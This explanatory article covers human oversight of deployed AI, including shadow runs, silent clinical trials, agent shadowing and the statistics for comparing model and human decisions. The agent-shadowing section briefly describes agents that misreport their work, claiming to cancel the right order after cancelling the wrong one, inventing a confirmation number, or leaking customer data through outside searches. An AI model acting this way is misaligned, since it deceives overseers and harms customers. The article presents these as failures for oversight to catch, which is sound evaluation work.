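# Human-in-the-loop oversight of deployed AI systems: shadow mode, human review and override

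## What human-in-the-loop oversight means and what forms it takes

Human-in-the-loop oversight means keeping people involved in the decisions of a deployed AI system. In the strict sense, a decision does not take effect until a person has made or approved it. A looser arrangement, usually called human-on-the-loop, lets the system act by itself while a person watches and can step in. The reviewer is the person who checks the model's answers and may change them. An override is any change the reviewer makes, whether right or wrong.

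For example, Medica, a British company whose radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals, has used a program called qER since the end of 2020 to look for bleeding inside the skull on CT images. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) describes how the radiologists work with it. When qER detects a bleed, it flags the scan in the radiologist's worklist and adds an image outlining the suspect area. The radiologist reads the scan and writes the report. A second radiologist later reviews a random sample of the finished cases.

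### Forms of human involvement

Medica's routine is one of several that a hospital could choose for the same scan. The most cautious is shadow mode, also called a silent trial in medicine, in which the program analyses live scans but saves its answers to a file that nobody treating the patient sees. An NHS service evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, began this way. Staff reviewed the program's output afterwards, so it could not affect a patient's care in the meantime.

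Once doctors can see the program's answers, they can use them as advice. Medica's radiologists do this, as did doctors in 67 Moscow hospitals, who could consult or ignore the results of three competing programs. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) covers the use of those programs from 2022 to 2024. The program has a larger role under approval before action. For example, it may draft a report that a radiologist has to sign before it reaches the ward.

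In review after action, the system acts before a person reviews what it did. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight university tutors who read the logs of an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. The tutors commented on at least five conversations a week, but the students had already received their answers. The lecturer fed the comments back into the assistant only once during the study, and the tutors remained unsure whether their corrections mattered.

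A sampled audit does the same thing with less work, because a person checks only a random share of cases. Medica's audit sampled 1,416 of 27,432 scans, about 5%. In Moscow, experts checked 80 random scans a month for each program. The last form is the emergency stop, the power to switch the system off or narrow its use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clinical lead who suspends a program for the type of finding it keeps getting wrong and reports the fault to the vendor.

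Most deployers combine several of these. Medica and the Moscow hospitals both paired advice with a sampled audit.

### In the loop and on the loop

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a causal test to distinguish a person "in the loop" from one "on the loop". If the process can't produce an output without the person, they are in the loop and their role is constitutive. If it can, but the person could have prevented, changed or overridden the output, they are on the loop and their role is corrective. Baum and Laux compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. They think the usual phrases misleadingly suggest that the difference is distance from the machine.

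The test separates arrangements that look almost alike. A well-known scale of automation, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, has a level at which the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. One level up, the computer acts unless the person objects within a limited time. If the reviewer is away, the computer acts only at the higher level. A compulsory signature therefore counts as in the loop, however routinely people give it, because nothing goes ahead without it.

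Corrective involvement also differs in timing. A person can intervene in real time, review afterwards and so affect only later decisions, or set limits in advance. A car's emergency braking is too fast for anyone to correct, but someone can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux hold that elapsed time matters less than whether the correction can arrive before the output takes effect. So if an office holds back a batch of decisions until it has reviewed them all, they class the review as real-time correction with a delay. This seems to be a mistake, because if the batch cannot be released without the review, the reviewer is a gate by their own definition.

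By this test, advice and approval are in the loop in the head scan example, because neither produces a report without a radiologist. Review after action, sampled audit and the emergency stop are on the loop. Shadow mode is neither in nor on the loop, because the program's answer has no effect.

Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop depends on the decision. Gaube and colleagues describe insulin pumps that rely on the wearer's input for doses at meals, which puts the wearer in the loop, but adjust the background dose by themselves, often while the wearer sleeps, which puts the wearer on the loop.

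Baum and Laux go further and reserve the term "human oversight" for people on the loop who are prepared and able to intervene. They argue that someone who clicks "approve" on every case without reading it is in the loop but oversees nothing. This definition is a stipulation. They chose not to survey how other writers use the terms, and many people will still use "overseer" for someone who reviews cases carefully before approving them. But the underlying point is sound, because a signature doesn't prove that the person who approved a case thought about it.

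They also ask whether the reviewer could have reached the same judgement without the system. A judge can weigh a risk score against everything else in the file, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay has no separate view to compare it with. A review is less useful the more it depends on the system being reviewed. This is a good reason for the second radiologist in Medica's audit to look at the original scan before seeing the earlier report and the program's image.

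### The oversight cycle

Gaube and colleagues describe an overseer's work as a cycle of four steps, which are to monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. They also call it an "observe-think-act" process. Each intervention changes the system, and the overseer then monitors the changed system.

Their example is again a head CT. A radiologist compares the program's output with the scan and notices a false finding (monitor). She judges that the error could hurt the patient (assess), chooses to override it (decide) and changes the report (intervene). In a slower, parallel cycle, a clinical safety officer follows error trends on a dashboard and weighs what they mean for patients, and a governance committee may then restrict the program to certain patient groups. Gaube and colleagues call the radiologist's part real-time oversight and the slower part systemic oversight. They add a compliance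 layer, which enforces regulations and contracts. A reviewer who finds a fault she cannot fix, such as repeated failures on one scanner, reports it to the people who can.

The cycle can break at any step. The reviewer must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. She then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and there must be something she can do in the time she has. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer with too little checking, breaks the cycle at the start.

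This conceptual framework came out of a week-long seminar in 2025 and has not yet been tested in a trial. Its developers applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis by filling in a template for each. In the hiring case, writing down who did what revealed a risk that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility. This is useful for planning, but the exercise did not measure whether oversight was effective, which Gaube and colleagues define as making harm rarer or milder.

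### The basic measures

Almost every later question about review involves counting errors, and the terms are easiest to learn from real counts. In Medica's audit, the second radiologists found bleeding in 112 of 1,315 scans. The program had flagged 165 scans, 96 of them correctly.

| Measure | What it means here | Result in the Medica audit |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | The program reports a bleed where there is none | 69 scans |
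| False negative | The program misses a bleed | 16 scans |
| Sensitivity | Share of real bleeds that the program flags | 96 of 112, or 85.7% |
| Specificity | Share of bleed-free scans that it leaves unflagged | 1,134 of 1,203, or 94.3% |
| Base rate | Share of all scans that show a bleed | 112 of 1,315, or 8.5% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random scan with a bleed gets a higher score than a random scan without one | Not calculated |

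AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Programs like qER give each scan a score between 0 and 1 and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bleeds but also raises more false alarms. Sensitivity and specificity describe performance at one threshold, while AUROC summarizes it across all thresholds. Pettet and colleagues could not calculate AUROC because they had no access to the scores. They cite an earlier regulatory study of 1,320 American scans in which qER's AUROC was above 0.97.

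The base rate is the measure that people most often forget. Overall the program agreed with the auditors on 93.5% of scans, which sounds impressive until one notices that a program that never flagged anything would have agreed on 91.5%. The base rate also governs how far a reviewer can trust a flag. At Medica 58% of flagged scans really showed a bleed. With the same sensitivity and specificity but bleeds in only 1% of scans, about one flag in eight would be correct. At 32%, the share in the Moscow sample, it would be seven in eight. (This assumes that both rates hold steady when the mix of patients changes, and often they do not.)

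These numbers are only as reliable as the diagnoses used to check them. At Medica, a single radiologist made the final decision on each case after seeing the program's output, so Pettet and colleagues use "agreement" for what the table lists as sensitivity and specificity. Pettet and colleagues all work for Medica or for Qure.ai, the program's developer. The counts also give every miss equal weight, although eight of the nine missed bleeds around the surface of the brain were small or tiny.

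The Moscow study had two experts per scan. Out of 1,101 bleeds, radiologists who had the programs' results missed 12 and the programs alone missed 45, with no bleed missed by both. Khoruzhaya and colleagues take this as a case for using the two together. It may well be one, but the study has a similar weakness. The experts could see the radiologists' reports and the programs' results, which made reported bleeds easier to find, so they may have overlooked bleeds that neither had reported. The programs had flagged all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed, so the radiologists had the correct answer available but did not include it in their reports.

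### Where the practice comes from

The vocabulary comes from several sources, which is part of why people talk past each other. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces three of them. In aviation, the human is an operator who supervises automation and has to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human is the person who authorises a consequential act, and Baum and Laux note that whether this person is in or on the loop bears on whether the use of force is lawful. In machine learning, the human was often an annotator who labelled the examples the learning system selected as the ones it was least sure of. An annotator shapes the next version of the model and may never see a live decision.

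The parallel running of computer systems was a forerunner of shadow mode. A company replacing its payroll software would run the old and new programs side by side for a few pay periods, compare the results and switch over once they matched. Two payroll programs should agree exactly, but in shadow mode a model and a doctor can disagree without anyone knowing at first which is wrong.

### How common human checking is

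The best-known figures for recent systems concern agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They report that 74% rely on people to evaluate the agent's output, while 52% have another language model judge it and 42% use fixed rules. They also found that 68% of the agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

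The 74% figure represents only 23 people. The survey drew 306 valid responses, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use, but every question was optional and only 31 people answered this one. Even with a random sample of that size, the margin of error would run from roughly 57% to 86%, and this sample was not random. Pan and colleagues recruited through events at Berkeley, an industry meetup, an online course and their own professional networks. Respondents could also select several methods, so the answers show how many teams use human checking, but not whether they depend "primarily" on it, as the paper's summary claims.

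"Evaluation" also covers both approval of live decisions and experts' help with building test questions before launch. The interviews describe daily use more clearly. In one company, the agent proposes a fix for a failing computer system and an engineer carries it out, which is approval before action. Two others have a language model rate its confidence in each response. They send the doubtful responses to experts and spot-check a random share of the rest. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed rates for a field that was changing during the study.

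## Setting up a shadow run

In a shadow run, a model answers live cases but nobody uses the answers. Hospitals have several other names for this, and McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list "silent trial", "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation". They point out that, besides testing accuracy, such a run can check whether the model fits the clinic's routine and whether patient data stay secure, and can help set the thresholds between risk categories.

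### The procedure

The deployer begins by freezing the model version and the decision threshold. If either changes during the run, the log mixes the results of two systems. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) shows why the threshold matters. The model, EAGLE, examines slides of lung tumours and predicts whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which determines the choice of drug. At Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, a rapid laboratory test gives a first answer, and full sequencing follows two or three weeks later. Campanella and colleagues wanted to skip the rapid test whenever EAGLE was nearly certain. They chose three pairs of cut-offs on samples from earlier patients and kept them for a four-month silent trial on 197 new samples. The loosest pair would have made 43% of the rapid tests unnecessary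 in both sets of samples. The strictest pair would have made 25% unnecessary in the earlier samples but only 18% in the trial. Choosing the cut-offs on the new samples would have hidden this shortfall.

The model then needs a connection to the live system, and it should receive only information available when the decision is made. A model that scores patients on admission must not receive a diagnosis code that a clerk enters after discharge. At Amsterdam UMC, according to *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction*, the software runs every morning on all heart patients who have an outpatient appointment that day, so it can use only what the record contains by then.

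Next, the deployer hides the model's scores from the staff, because a doctor who has seen a score no longer gives an independent opinion to compare it with. The simplest method is to store the scores on a server that only the researchers can open. Amsterdam UMC writes them into the health record, where researchers can reach them but clinicians do not use them in care. This tests the software more realistically, but somebody has to check that the scores do not appear on a clinician's screen. The team should also agree beforehand what to do if a researcher reading the log notices an urgent finding that the staff have missed. Telling the staff ends the blinding for that case, but staying silent could harm the patient.

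The log should record the inputs exactly as the model received them, along with the output, the model version and the times. It should also show when the model produced no output. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide for teams that automate work on software projects, recommends saving each prediction when the system makes it, because reconstructing it later from other logs is unreliable. Times matter because a correct answer can come too late to be useful. EAGLE's results were ready a median of 44 minutes after the molecular laboratory registered the sample, compared with about 49 hours for the rapid test.

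Finally, the team collects what the staff decided and what happened afterwards. For EAGLE, the sequencing result settled each case within weeks. The Amsterdam model predicts unplanned admission or death within two years, so complete outcomes for its first patients will take two years from their appointments. If there will never be an outcome to check against, people can judge a sample of the decisions by hand. *Shadow mode deployments*, by nlathia, describes a company that wanted to send customers automatic answers to their messages. It ran the classifiers in shadow mode and had staff check a sample of their decisions. Within days it knew how many of the proposed answers were right and how many suitable messages the classifiers had missed. GitHub adds that a team should record who made each later correction, since an edit by another script is weaker evidence than one by a trusted person.

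The length of the run depends on how many outcomes it needs to collect. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a model for predicting a bowel infection ran silently for almost a year on 26,864 stays, only 188 of which ended in the infection. A one-month run would have covered more than 2,000 stays but only about 16 infections.

### Two designs with the same name

People use "shadow mode" for two comparisons. One is between a new model and the model it may replace. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn by trial and error, describes this design for computer networks. The existing controller keeps managing the traffic while the new one records what it would have done. If both receive the same data, any disagreement comes from the models.

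This design has a weakness when one decision affects the next. Suppose the new controller would have rerouted traffic at noon, but the old one did not. At one minute past noon, the new controller is responding to a network that its own decision would have changed. The log therefore records its individual decisions but not what would have happened if it had made them all in sequence. This hardly matters for head scans, because one patient's scan does not depend on the program's answer about the last one. The textbook recommends a shadow run before an A/B test, in which the new system handles a share of the cases. According to nlathia, a shadow run tests whether the system gives good answers, while an A/B test shows whether those answers change what customers do.

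The other design compares a model with people. Its results are harder to interpret because the people usually have information that the model lacks. A doctor, for example, has spoken to the patient and examined her, so a disagreement may come from missing information rather than poor judgement on either side.

Some studies use the term "shadow mode" for evaluations that did not run on live cases. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* uses it for a comparison of a language model's antibiotic choices with those of clinicians in 493 admissions. The study was retrospective, so it could not test whether the model would have received the necessary data in time. It also scored the model and the clinicians against a set of prescribing rules and did not measure whether patients recovered. A buyer who reads that a product has passed a shadow-mode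 test should ask whether the model produced its answers while the cases were still open.

Carmakers made the term familiar to the public. In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars would carry self-driving technology running in "shadow mode", to learn when the system might have avoided or caused an accident if it had been in control (Chapman, 2016, *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars*). A later letter from Tesla, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, describes features that run in the background without moving the car's controls. Tesla compares them with its existing Autopilot and with what drivers do, so it uses both designs. These are the company's own descriptions of its method and aren't evidence of how safe the features are. Tesla's method also has the same problem as the network controller, because once the driver has braked, nobody can observe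 what would have happened if the software had steered instead.

### The Toronto kidney trial

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes an instructive shadow run that went badly at first. The run, at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. In many children the swelling clears up without treatment, but some have an obstruction that needs surgery. Doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some children also need tests that involve catheters and radioactive tracers. The model was meant to predict from an early ultrasound which children would have surgery, so that the others could avoid these tests.

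The development data held 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children. Kwong and colleagues set the threshold to reach 90% sensitivity because they considered a missed obstruction worse than a false alarm. From August to December 2020, the clinical team treated new patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions. This first silent set contained 523 scans, 136 of which showed obstructed kidneys.

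| Test data | Version of the model | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the development data | Images only | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent set | Images only | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent set | Age and side of the kidney added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent set | Same, with every age set to zero | 0.57 | 100% | 0.5% |
| First silent set | Same, with every side set to zero | 0.54 | 100% | 0.5% |
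| First silent set | Image format repaired, age and side included | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent set | Retrained, age and side included | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

On the first silent set, the model performed no better than chance. At the fixed threshold, it flagged every kidney, including all 387 without an obstruction. This gave it a sensitivity of 100%, which shows why sensitivity should not be reported alone. The confidence interval for the AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.50, so the model had probably given nearly every scan the same score.

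Kwong and colleagues looked for differences between the old patients and the new. The new children were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61, and the right kidney accounted for 42% of the obstructed scans instead of 36%. Both were plausible explanations, so the team gave the model the child's age and the side of the kidney as extra inputs, but this barely helped. They then blanked out each of these inputs in turn, and the AUROC rose slightly, which suggests the model had not needed them.

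The cause was the file format. The development images were JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files, some already processed and some not. Cropping and normalising the new images like the old ones did not solve the problem. The AUROC rose to 0.85 only after the team saved the processed images as JPEGs and loaded them again. JPEG compression slightly alters fine texture, and the model had probably come to rely on that texture. The study's abstract lists age, side and image format as the problems the team corrected, but the format explains almost all of the recovery. With the format fixed, the model reached 0.84 from the images alone.

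After the repair, the AUROC was 0.85, but specificity at the fixed threshold was still only 32%. If a clinic had switched the model on at this point, it would have raised a false alarm for about 263 of the 387 unobstructed kidneys, alarming most of the families whose children needed no operation. Only one flag in three would have been right. AUROC measures how well the model ranks the scans, regardless of the threshold. The ranking was good again, but the scores were still too high for the old threshold, as the sensitivity of 98% against a target of 90% also suggests.

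The team had tried several repairs on the first silent set and kept the one that worked, so the 0.85 was also not an independent result. They therefore added that set to the training data, retrained the model and tested it on a second silent set of 711 scans. The AUROC was 0.91 and specificity rose to 54%, short of the 69% in development. Obstructions were rarer in this set, at 75 scans, so only about one flag in five would have been correct.

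Kwong and colleagues also checked the retrained model for differences between groups of patients, and they conclude that it is safe for all of them because sensitivity was above 90% in each. Some of these groups are too small to support that conclusion. The second silent set held six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls and one in a child with swelling on both sides. They also state that specificity was above 50% in every group, but their own table gives 48% for swelling on the left. The 711 scans came from only 202 children, so the results are less certain than the number of scans suggests.

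The trial still served its purpose. No doctor saw the useless predictions of the first months, and the trial revealed a fault that further testing on the original files would not have exposed.

### Live data and research data

Models that read health records face a less visible version of the same problem, because researchers usually train them on a tidied copy of the hospital's data, while a live model has to use the record as it stands that day. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured the difference for the Michigan infection model in *Mind the Performance Gap*. Michigan's research database received its data between a day and a week late. For the silent run, the team built a second feed with a delay of less than eight hours.

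They then did something that any deployer can copy. Once the year was over, they extracted the data for the same patients again from the research database and ran the same model on them. This gave them three results to compare:

- AUROC in the previous year, from the research database: 0.778
- AUROC in the silent run, from the live feed: 0.767
- AUROC for the patients of the silent run, from the research database: 0.783

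The total loss was 0.778 − 0.767 = 0.011. The part due to the passing of time was 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005, so the new patients were slightly easier to predict, even though the silent run fell in the middle of the COVID-19 pandemic. The part due to the live feed was 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016, so the model lost accuracy because of the data feed.

These differences are small. The 95% confidence interval for the total loss runs from −0.033 to 0.056, and Ötles and colleagues say the effect of the feed was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't prove that live feeds harm models. The pattern also reversed for the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where lower is better. It worsened from 0.163 to 0.189, mostly because of the passage of time.

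The study is more useful for its list of what went wrong. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the two sources at least once, though only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient days. The live feed failed completely on 10 days. In 46 hospital stays the two sources gave very different risk scores, and 41 of those included long stretches of failed days. Other differences came from how hospitals keep records. Doctors cancel or change medication orders after entering them, and the flag for an abnormal laboratory result can arrive up to a day after the result. The two sources also translated the same ward codes differently.

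Some of this is easy to fix. Both sources can use the same processing code, which fixes the problem with the ward codes. For medication, Ötles and colleagues replaced orders with records of the doses nurses gave, which change less afterwards. The more thorough solution is to keep a copy of the database as it was at each moment, so that researchers can train the next model on the data a live model would have received.

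Elsewhere the drop from development to live use has been larger. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, tested at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, that predicts whether a child with heart disease will stay longer than three days. It was right in 88% of cases on older records and in about 78% of 1,052 admissions during a six-month silent run. Rigny and colleagues call the live results consistent with the earlier test, which is generous given that the error rate rose from 12% to about 22%. A different mix of patients cannot fully explain the drop, because the model became worse at recognising both short and long stays.

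EAGLE's performance, by contrast, barely dropped, with an AUROC on primary tumours of 0.896 on the earlier samples and 0.890 in the silent trial. A deployer can't tell in advance which of these results to expect, and this is the best argument for doing the run.

### How hospitals run silent trials

Few hospitals publish such runs, and those that do report different things. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (final version in *Nature Health*, February 2026) looked for silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. According to the preprint, 75 of the 891 articles found in the search qualified. Most reported AUROC and similar technical measures. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was wrong with the patients in that clinic, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly. The review also found relatively little about how staff would work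 with the model.

The first of these gaps is the more serious. A trial that logs thousands of predictions but compares them with unreliable labels tests little beyond the software connection. The Toronto trial counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, but the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes.

No formal guidelines for silent trials exist yet. McCradden leads the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), a project to write them. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) quotes her as hoping that silent trials will become a mandatory part of adopting AI in medicine. She also worked on both the review and the Toronto trial, so the case for silent trials comes largely from people who run them, but the Toronto results do support it. A mandate would be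 more useful once a standard specifies what a trial must check, because a hospital could otherwise comply by running a model unseen for a month and reporting an AUROC.

### Shadowing an agent

The deployer has to block an agent's actions during a shadow run, but the agent's later steps depend on the results of its earlier ones, so blocking them can make the test meaningless. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, defines shadow mode for agents as running them on real inputs while blocking external writes and irreversible actions. It recommends using shadow mode to find out how often the agent meets unfamiliar cases and whether it leaks private information in real work.

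GitHub's guide breaks the process into smaller steps. A workflow first only reports its findings. It then prepares the exact changes it would make, called "staged" writes, which the system holds back for people to inspect. If that is not enough, the workflow makes real changes to a separate copy of the target, and after that it may write to the live system. GitHub uses "shadow" only for the copy, whereas the survey uses it for any run on real inputs with writes blocked, so two teams that say they have shadowed an agent may have run different tests.

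| Variant | What the deployer learns | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed actions only | Whether the agent understands the cases and suggests sensible steps | The exact changes it would make |
| Staged writes | Whether each prepared change is right | Permissions, duplicate or colliding changes, and how the agent continues after a change |
| Copy of the target system | Whether the changes work and what state they leave behind | Live users, current data and outside services that the copy lacks |

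The gap in the second row is easy to underestimate. For example, an agent that handles refunds might cancel an order, receive a confirmation number and email that number to the customer. If the system holds back the cancellation, there is no number, and the agent either stops or invents one. The reviewer can judge the first step, but the later steps follow from a situation that would not arise in live use. Staged writes therefore suit agents whose tasks end in a single change, such as labelling a bug report.

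A copy of the live environment lets the agent finish the task. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises organisations to run complete workflows in an environment as close to the real one as possible. It also advises them to check the final output, which files the agent wrote, which database records it changed and which outside services it called. These checks can reveal, for example, that an agent cancelled the wrong order while reporting that it had cancelled the right one. But a copy goes out of date, and it has no real customers who might reply angrily or change an order while the agent is working. Some teams replace outside services with mock versions that return prepared answers, but these can only imitate failures that someone anticipated.

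The copy is essential if the agent is still learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models by trial and error, requires a sandboxed copy, mock services or a dry run for any agent whose actions have real effects. An agent in training explores by trying actions that nobody planned, and on a live site it could take thousands of irreversible ones overnight.

An agent that is blocked from writing can still do harm during a shadow run, for example by typing a customer's name into an outside search engine, so the deployer has to treat outgoing queries as actions too.

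### What a hidden model cannot show

None of these variants can show how people will respond to the model's answers, because nobody acts on them during the run. The Toronto team surveyed families, and 68% of the 44 who replied supported the use of AI in their child's care. But survey answers are a poor guide to what a parent or surgeon will do when shown a high probability of surgery. Campanella and colleagues ran a successful silent trial of EAGLE, but they accept that showing any benefit to patients would require a trial in which its predictions guide treatment.

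Experience in Kenya suggests that much can depend on how clinicians respond to a model's advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 patient visits at 16 primary care clinics where staff could see a language model's advice. Physicians who reviewed the records found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, possibly including some of the same ones, the final notes no longer contained a risk that had been present in the clinician's first version. A shadow run could have counted the harmful recommendations, but it could not have shown that clinicians would keep more than half of them, or how often the advice would help clinicians correct their own mistakes.

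## Comparing the model's answers with the human's

A shadow run produces two answers for each case, the model's and the human's. The simplest way to compare them is to calculate the share of cases on which they match. This share is a poor guide to how good the model is, because people make mistakes too and a model can make the same ones.

### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose a loan officer and a model answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases and each gets 80 wrong, an accuracy of 92%. If they make mistakes on the same 80 cases, they agree on every case, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. If they make mistakes on different cases, they disagree on 160 and agree on 84%. Their agreement can therefore be anywhere from 84% to 100% with the same two accuracies. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 85% of cases.

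Very high agreement between two imperfect judges is therefore a sign that they share errors. At 97% agreement, the officer and the model would disagree on 30 cases and share 65 of their 80 mistakes. If the officer later reviewed the model's answers, she would probably approve those 65. Models that learn from past human decisions are especially prone to sharing human errors.

Agreement is also a poor way to infer the model's accuracy from the human's. If the officer is right on 92% of cases and the model agrees with the officer on 90%, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 82% to 98%.

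### Cohen's kappa

When nearly every case gets the same answer, two judges will agree most of the time even if one of them pays no attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above what chance would produce and divides it by the most that was available above chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the officer and the model each approve 95% of 1,000 applications, and their answers match on 93%.

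| | Model approves | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Officer approves | 915 | 35 |
| Officer rejects | 35 | 15 |

Two people who approved 95% of cases at random would both approve 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time and both reject 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and kappa is (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.26. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The value is so low because, as the table shows, the model rejected only 15 of the 50 applications that the officer rejected.

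Kappa's weakness is that it depends on how common each answer is. If a model reproduces 90% of an officer's approvals and 90% of her rejections, kappa is 0.80 when she approves half of all applications but 0.43 when she approves 95%, although the model matches her just as well on each kind of case. A difference in kappa between two branches may therefore reflect only their different approval rates. Biswas, of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, warns in *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output* that common methods of measuring agreement between yes-or-no tests are not necessarily appropriate. It is safer to report the two rates separately, such as 96% of the officer's approvals and 30% of her rejections, though they still measure only how well the model imitates her.

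### Counting only the disagreements

To tell whether the model or the human is more accurate, someone has to establish the right answers. The comparison is paired because both answered the same cases. A case that both get right or both get wrong adds the same amount to each score, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree.

McNemar's test checks whether the human and the model differ in accuracy, using only the cases where exactly one of them was right. Let *b* be the number of cases where only the human was right and *c* the number where only the model was. If the two were equally accurate, each of these cases would be like a coin toss, and *b* and *c* would differ only by luck. The test calculates (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*), which would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time by luck alone. When *b* + *c* is small, an exact calculation with the binomial distribution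 (the mathematics of coin tosses) is more reliable.

If the human is right on 920 of 1,000 cases and the model on 940, with *b* = 30 and *c* = 50, the statistic is 20² / 80 = 5 and the p-value is about 0.025. Someone who compared 92% with 94% as if they came from separate groups of cases would get a p-value of about 0.08 and might conclude that the run was too short.

The test leaves out the 30 cases that both got wrong, so it can show that the model does better than the human even when both perform poorly.

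### Blind adjudication

Sometimes the outcome shows who was right, as the sequencing result did for the lung tumours in New York. Otherwise experts have to judge, and they should not know which answer came from the model, since an expert who distrusts software or who trained the staff member may be biased. Removing the names isn't always enough, because a language model's explanation is often longer and tidier than a busy clerk's note. It helps to show only the two decisions, without explanations, and to vary their order. The expert should also see only what was known at the time of the decision, and should preferably write down an answer before seeing the model's and the staff member's.

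To save work, many teams send the experts only the cases where the model and the human disagree. In medical testing this practice is called discrepant resolution. The FDA's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives special attention to its problems. The Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff* reports that an earlier FDA draft called the method inadequate, on its own, for evaluating a new test against an imperfect standard.

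Having experts review only the cases where a model and staff disagree can overstate the model's accuracy. Suppose a model matches the staff on 900 of 1,000 cases, so its accuracy against their answers is 90%. Experts review the 100 disagreements and side with the model on 50, so the team reports an accuracy of 95%. This procedure can only raise the score, because nobody has checked the 900 agreements for mistakes. If the model and the staff were both wrong on 40 of those, the true figure is 91%.

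The remedy is to also give the experts a random sample of the agreements, mixed in with the disagreements so that they cannot tell which is which. If the team samples one agreement in ten, each error found in that sample counts as ten in the total, because each sampled agreement also represents nine that nobody checked.

### A worked case from home-care scheduling

*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) follows this procedure closely enough to serve as an example, although it compared two AI models and used a human only as the judge. The system it studied is used by agencies that send caregivers to people's homes. When a shift needs filling, the system decides whether to ask each caregiver to take it, which can require up to 1,000 decisions per shift. The company was using a commercial language model and wanted to know whether a smaller, cheaper one, trained on about 11,600 recorded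 decisions, could replace it.

Wang ran the small model on 880 recorded cases that it had not trained on. It matched the production model's decisions on 803 of them, or 91%. A professional scheduler then judged 192 of the cases without knowing which model had given which answer. These were the 77 cases on which the models disagreed, 66 of the 568 that both had approved and 49 of the 235 that both had rejected.

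When the two models disagreed, the scheduler sided with the small model 48 times and with the production model 29 times (exact binomial test, p = 0.040). After reweighting to all 880 cases, the small model's accuracy was 88.8% and the production model's was 86.6%. The 2.2-point gap equals (48 − 29) / 880 because only the disagreements affect the difference in a paired comparison.

The published rates also fit a scheduler who rejected 7 of the 66 shared approvals and would have approved 2 of the 49 shared rejections. Each sampled approval stands for 568 / 66 = 8.6 cases and each sampled rejection for 235 / 49 = 4.8, so these 9 errors stand for about 70. That is more than the 48 mistakes that only the production model made or the 29 that only the small model made. A study confined to the disagreements would have missed all 70. A study that included the agreements without reweighting them would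 have put the models' accuracy at 80% and 70% and made the gap look almost five times as large as it was.

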